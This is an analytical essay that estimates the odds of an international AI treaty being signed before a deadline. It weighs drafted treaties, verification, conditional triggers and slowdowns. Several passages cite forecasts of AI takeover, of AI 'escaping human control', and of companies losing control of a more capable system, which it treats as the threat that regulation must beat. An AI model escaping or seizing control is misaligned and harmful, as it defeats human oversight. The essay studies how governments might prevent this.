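A simple formula combines the two estimates. Suppose that both the lag and the time left until the deadline follow lognormal distributions, which means that each is as likely to exceed double its median as to fall below half of it. If the two are also independent, the chance that governments sign in time is

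P = Φ[(ln D − ln L) / √(σL² + σD²)]

- P is the probability that governments sign the agreement before the deadline.
- L is the median lag, in years from the risk awareness moments to signature.
- D is the median time until the deadline, in years.
- ln is the natural logarithm.
- σL and σD measure how uncertain the lag and the deadline are. They are the standard deviations of the two logarithms.
- Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, so equal medians give even odds.

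Both spreads are assumptions. Setting σL to 0.42 reproduces Guest's range of two to eight years around a median of four. Setting σD to 0.8 makes the deadline much less certain than the lag. With a median of three years, the deadline has a 90% range from about ten months to eleven years, with about an 8% chance of coming within one year and a 50% chance of coming within three. These probabilities are close to Christiano's figures for takeover. The last chance to prevent a takeover must come before the takeover, so on his forecasts a median of three years may be too long.

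For L = 4 and D = 3, the difference between the logarithms is 1.10 − 1.39 = −0.29. Dividing this by the square root, 0.90, gives −0.32, and Φ(−0.32) is about 0.38. The last column below shows the result multiplied by Guest's 40% chance that serious talks begin.

| Median time to the deadline | Chance of signing in time if talks begin | Chance including whether talks begin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.38 | 0.15 |
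| 5 years | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 10 years | 0.84 | 0.34 |

The second step, whether governments negotiate at all, lowers the chance of success considerably. That chance is higher with three years if governments are certain to negotiate (0.38) than with ten years if they might not (0.34).

A superhuman AI researcher is expected sooner. If its arrival were the deadline, D would be about one year on Lifland and colleagues' forecast, and the chance would fall to 0.06 even if talks were certain.

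The ozone case suggests a longer lag. The Montreal Protocol was signed 13 years after the first ozone warning. Setting L to 13 years and counting from today gives only about 0.05 for a three-year deadline. But the warning about AI came in June 2016, and 13 years after that is 2029. Counted from official recognition, the ozone treaty took about 12 years. The same lag for AI would end in early 2036, nine years from now, and setting L to nine years gives 0.11.

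### Testing the assumptions

The calculation counts the lag from today. The AI incidents of 2026 may have caused a risk awareness moment in Congress, but the evidence is weaker for the White House and for China, and Guest's 40% depends on the assumption that officials and the public in both the US and China are alarmed. If the lag starts a year from now, a lag of median length would end five years from today.

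Guest's forecast also covers only the time until an agreement is signed. Guest gave a 70% chance that countries would be following the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing it. But controls began almost two years after signature under the Montreal Protocol, about three and a half years under the NPT, and more than four years under the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI agreement that depended on new chips and foreign inspectors could easily take as long. Adding three years to Guest's median of four gives seven.

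The table below keeps the same spreads and assumes that talks begin.

| Median lag from today | 3-year deadline | 5-year deadline | 10-year deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (Guest, to signature) | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 4.5 years (controls six months after signature) | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| 5 years (clock starts in a year) | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 7 years (controls three years after signature) | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
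| 8 years (both delays) | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Multiplying by 0.4 again gives about a 6–13% chance for an agreement that has to be working within three years, depending on which row between 4.5 and eight years applies.

The spreads matter less than the medians. With L = 4 and D = 3, lowering σD from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the chance from 0.38 to 0.31, and raising it to 1.2 increases the chance to 0.41. More uncertainty about the deadline helps here only because it makes a late deadline more likely.

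The assumption that the lag and the deadline are independent is harder to defend, because a sudden jump in AI's abilities would bring the deadline closer and also frighten governments into negotiating faster. If the jump cut both times in half, the odds would not change, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two medians. The jump helps when it shortens the lag by a larger fraction than it shortens the deadline. If it cut the lag from four years to two and the deadline from five to three, the chance of signing in time would rise from 0.60 to 0.67. If it cut the lag only to three years and the deadline to two, the chance would fall to 0.33.

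The Chernobyl treaties show that a shock can greatly shorten negotiations, but governments already had guidelines to copy and accepted only light duties. A shock could also raise Guest's 40%, which might matter more than any time saved. But the shock may come too late, as Guest warns the most persuasive evidence may.

A national law could take less time. Most of the SAFE AI Act could apply in about two years if Congress passed it quickly, which is 0.67 of a three-year deadline. This estimate excludes the considerable chance that Congress passes nothing, and the law would not bind developers in China.

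## Ways to shorten the wait, and what they cost

Governments adopted two treaties within five months of Chernobyl partly because the IAEA had already written guidelines they could copy. They could prepare for AI in the same way, and also save time during negotiations and after signature. Some of these shortcuts have few drawbacks, but others save time by weakening the rule or giving somebody a lot of power.

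### Treaties in a drawer

Wilkinson and colleagues, who doubt that serious global rules will come before an AI crisis, want governments to draft treaties now and keep them ready. Their precedent is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to HFCs. The United States led the writing of a full draft years before enough governments were willing to accept it. Having the draft ready sped up the final agreement, but drafting in advance does little to shorten the time governments take to want a treaty.

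The drafters would settle the scope and main duties in advance and write the rest as separate parts, because nobody knows whether the crisis will involve banks, weapons or something else. Governments could also agree on "red lines", such as AI that helps design biological weapons, and on how to respond if someone crossed one. Some preparation doesn't require a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, for instance, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

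The fullest draft for frontier AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete treaty text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, while admitting that the political will for it did not exist. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for smaller runs above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

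Numbers like these go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model trained at the limit four years after drafting would be as capable as one trained with 81 times as much computing at the time of drafting. Governments would have to renegotiate the number that the draft was supposed to settle. Drafters' time is probably better spent on the clauses on inspections, disputes and withdrawal, which should last longer.

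Wilkinson and colleagues also want AI safety institutes to have a formal role in a crisis, in addition to testing models and giving advice. National laws could let governments demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system once a condition set in the law is met. A country can do this alone, though the institutes would need more money and might have to compete with older agencies for authority.

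### Two countries and an end date

Trade talks with fewer parties tend to finish sooner, so it makes sense to start with only a few countries. Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China and invite others later. The two countries would first set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs. These steps could come fairly quickly, but binding limits would come only in the fourth of six stages.

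A deal between two countries also leaves other countries free to catch up. Scher and colleagues think catching up would take a couple of years, so the two would have to bring the others into the deal or restrain them within about that time.

An end date might also speed up the talks, since agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. If an end date did halve Guest's estimate of four years, the chance of signing before a three-year deadline would rise from 0.38 to 0.67, assuming talks begin.

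*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes a five-year limit on training compute, with a possible two-year extension. During that time, a new organization would work out when members could safely relax the limit. The proposal partly follows the framework treaty on ozone, but Finke would impose the limit immediately and leave only the conditions for lifting it to be decided later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned.

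Finke acknowledges two problems with a fixed end date. Developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last years preparing to race ahead, and its opponents know when to lobby. Scher and colleagues prefer a treaty of unlimited duration because making superintelligence safe could take decades.

They also disagree about how easily a country should be able to leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest builders have taken to finish a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one. Scher and colleagues require twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke's exit clause would make countries more willing to sign the treaty, but the treaty could also collapse more easily.

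### From signature to inspectors

States can apply a treaty provisionally, which means carrying it out before it enters into force. They did this with the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe, which they signed in November 1990 and applied from July 1992. It entered into force that November, so provisional application saved less than four months of a two-year wait.

The longest-running example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governments applied provisionally from January 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But they had to follow much of it only where it didn't conflict with their existing laws. A state can also usually end provisional application by telling the others that it doesn't intend to join the treaty. These exceptions make provisional application a weak basis for an AI limit that companies and generals may dislike.

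An American president can also make some binding international agreements, called executive agreements, alone or with simple majorities in both houses of Congress, whereas a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. In September 2016, less than nine months after governments adopted the Paris climate agreement, President Obama brought the United States into it without a Senate vote. Finke describes how the United States then left once the terms allowed it, soon rejoined, and began leaving again four years later.

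Executive agreements aren't always faster than treaties. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on missile defences and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Congress approved the interim agreement by simple majority, but both took effect on the same day that October. If an AI agreement required companies to admit foreign inspectors, the president would probably need a new law from Congress anyway.

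Developing ways to verify compliance before a treaty exists looks more useful. For chemical weapons, a commission did this work after states had signed the treaty. For AI, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start now by locating chips, tracing sales, paying for research on tamper-resistant hardware and running trial inspections.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, rate customs and financial records as the most feasible verification method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally monitoring features built into chips. Satellites can spot a data centre with more than 10,000 H100s by its size, heat and power lines, but smaller clusters are harder to find. Software updates could make existing chips report their location, but owners could refuse to install them.

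In the earlier calculation, meeting a five-year deadline was much more likely when controls started six months after signature instead of three years. No other step after signature seems likely to save as much time. A government can also begin this work alone, and it would still know more about where the chips are if no treaty ever came.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

Governments could also agree now on duties that begin only when AI crosses some threshold. In a 2024 article in the journal *Science*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for "if-then commitments" of this kind. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a later paper from the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, suggests putting them in a treaty under which countries would halt unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control.

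The proposal offers 0.002% a year as a possible limit on that risk, which it describes as the level we accept for nuclear reactors. But it leaves the safety institutes to decide when AI is too close. One reader objected that this meant somebody else would have to work out the crucial details. Scholefield and colleagues supply several of them in their 2025 version:

1. Safety institutes set a threshold of training compute and revise it as algorithms improve. Every model above it comes under the treaty, ideally including military ones.
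2. Public evaluators test each of these models during development, with access to its inner workings. The institutes may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks are below a set level.
3. Accredited private auditors check how well the developer protects its work from theft, and separately how well it manages risk.
4. If the institutes find an unacceptable risk, the developer's government must make it pause.

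Crossing the compute threshold therefore triggers only the audits, while the pause depends on a judgment about risk. Compute is fairly easy to measure, but the lowest thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed differ by a factor of up to 10,000, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations.

Judging the risk is harder. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. If a model can't answer difficult biology questions, it probably won't help anyone make a biological weapon, but answering them doesn't show that it would help a beginner make one. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, suggests starting from evidence that would convince a politician, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make a weapon with AI's help. Such a trial would take time and would cover only one danger.

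### When the trigger is missed or disputed

The trigger could fail without anyone noticing. Better algorithms might produce a dangerous model below the compute threshold, or the tests might miss what a larger model can do. This is one reason Scher and colleagues reject waiting. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who can train another, and by then there will be more chips in more places.

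People already disagree about whether one voluntary trigger has been met. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has roughly doubled the company's pace of progress. Anthropic wrote in a November 2026 stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's report, published the same week, as evidence that the company had already crossed it.

Two weeks later, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that common estimates greatly exaggerate the length of tasks AI can complete. For tasks that AI finishes 80% of the time, estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both Naam and Cotra could be right, because Naam is writing about the length of tasks and Cotra about the speed of progress. But a government that wanted to avoid a pause could still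 cite Naam against a rival that cited Cotra.

Scholefield and colleagues leave each government to stop its own developers, and their recommendations include no procedure for institutes that disagree. Scher and colleagues do include one, which gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The country must also open a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for inspection.

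However, calling an inspection requires consensus on a council whose first two members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of itself, much as the Soviet Union could veto investigations under the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft relies instead on each country's own intelligence agencies. As a last resort, it permits sabotage or military strikes against a project to build superintelligence. The threat of attack might deter cheating, but it would also make a disagreement over evidence far more dangerous.

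Finke's condition works the other way round, because the limit applies from the start and members must agree to lift it. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Requiring proof of danger before a pause then tends to let developers continue, while Finke's plan tends to keep the limit in place until the agreement expires. Scholefield and colleagues are somewhere in between, since they want the institutes to be convinced that a model's risk is acceptable.

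A conditional treaty should be easier to sign than an immediate pause, because countries give up little until the trigger is reached. But it still has to be in force by then, and it becomes less attractive as governments expect the trigger sooner. If they believed a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, signing a treaty with that trigger would be close to agreeing to stop now.

### Slowing AI to gain time

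An alternative to faster rulemaking is to slow AI development, which would give governments more time. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that being able to slow it worldwide would "likely be a good thing", according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

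They didn't all mean a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be. According to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the easiest international agreement to reach would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, followed by tests before release, then a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He thought a pause in overall development would be hardest.

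A slowdown stretches only the time left when it begins, so it has to start early. Suppose the deadline is three years away at today's pace. If development drops to half speed after s years, the new deadline is s + 2 × (3 − s) years from now. The last column below assumes treaty talks begin and uses Guest's median of four years, with the same spreads as before.

| Slowdown starts | Years until the deadline | Chance of signing a treaty in time |
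|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 0.38 |
| Now | 6 | 0.67 |
| In one year | 5 | 0.60 |
| In two years | 4 | 0.50 |

Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so anyone hoping to delay that step would have to act within months. If slowing AI itself required a treaty that took four years to complete, the slowdown would begin too late.

Companies or a single government could act that quickly, but they can't gain more time than their lead over everyone else. Finke estimates the American lead over China at about seven months. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies kept their current pace, the Chinese companies would catch up after 14 months. The best AI would then be seven months behind where it would have been without the slowdown, and Chinese companies would set the pace from there. Even a complete American halt would gain only seven months, unless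 Chinese companies depend on copying American advances and slow down too.

Cooperation between companies also creates legal risk. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that plaintiffs accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that harmed their paying subscribers. Amodei wants the government to waive antitrust rules for this kind of cooperation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that a few powerful laboratories in one country would then write the rules for everyone. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute calls the necessary international cooperation "highly unrealistic" at present. She suggests that governments could instead make companies more responsible for the risks they create, and restrict the electricity and water that data centres use.

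A slowdown gives negotiators more time, but they can still fail to reach an agreement. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The informal pause lasted almost three years, longer than many treaties take to negotiate, but the talks did not produce a treaty in that time. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later.

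### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, that affects all of these shortcuts. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs were a clear case, since they were already in wide use when the warning came.

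A quick AI treaty could easily get the details wrong. Its negotiators might leave out inspections to save time, as the negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention did in 1972. They might also set a bad limit on training computation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. That limit would forbid companies from training new models with as much computation as some models already in use in 2025, yet it might be too loose after a few years of better algorithms.

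Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct. Scher and colleagues propose holding a review conference every three years and letting a technical body adjust definitions in between, unless the council vetoes a change. Other researchers want to revise compute thresholds every couple of months.

Reviews help only if the parties can act on them. Parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have met to review it every five years since 1975 but have never amended it. The Montreal Protocol is a better model because its parties can adjust it quickly.

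Expiry dates can be just as weak. A national emergency in the United States ends after a year unless the president renews it, but the one President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later. This record suggests why Wilkinson and colleagues want courts and transparency rules to restrain any emergency powers over AI.

An expiry date had more effect when Congress had to vote on renewal. Six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which made it easier for the government to obtain business records. That power had an end date. Congress renewed it several times, banned its use for bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and let it lapse in 2020. The power lasted more than 18 years, but the repeated votes gave opponents a chance to change the law. Because the officials who use a power are rarely the best judges of when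 to give it up, emergency powers over AI should probably expire unless the legislature renews them.

If a limit on AI turns out to be too strict, governments can raise it, although people will have gone without some medicines and other benefits in the meantime. If companies lose control of a system more capable than they are, they may not get a second chance. This difference is a good argument for acting early, provided the chance of losing control is more than negligible. But acting early might also do harm that is hard to undo. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty, which would put AI chips in central facilities and track researchers, could help an authoritarian government.
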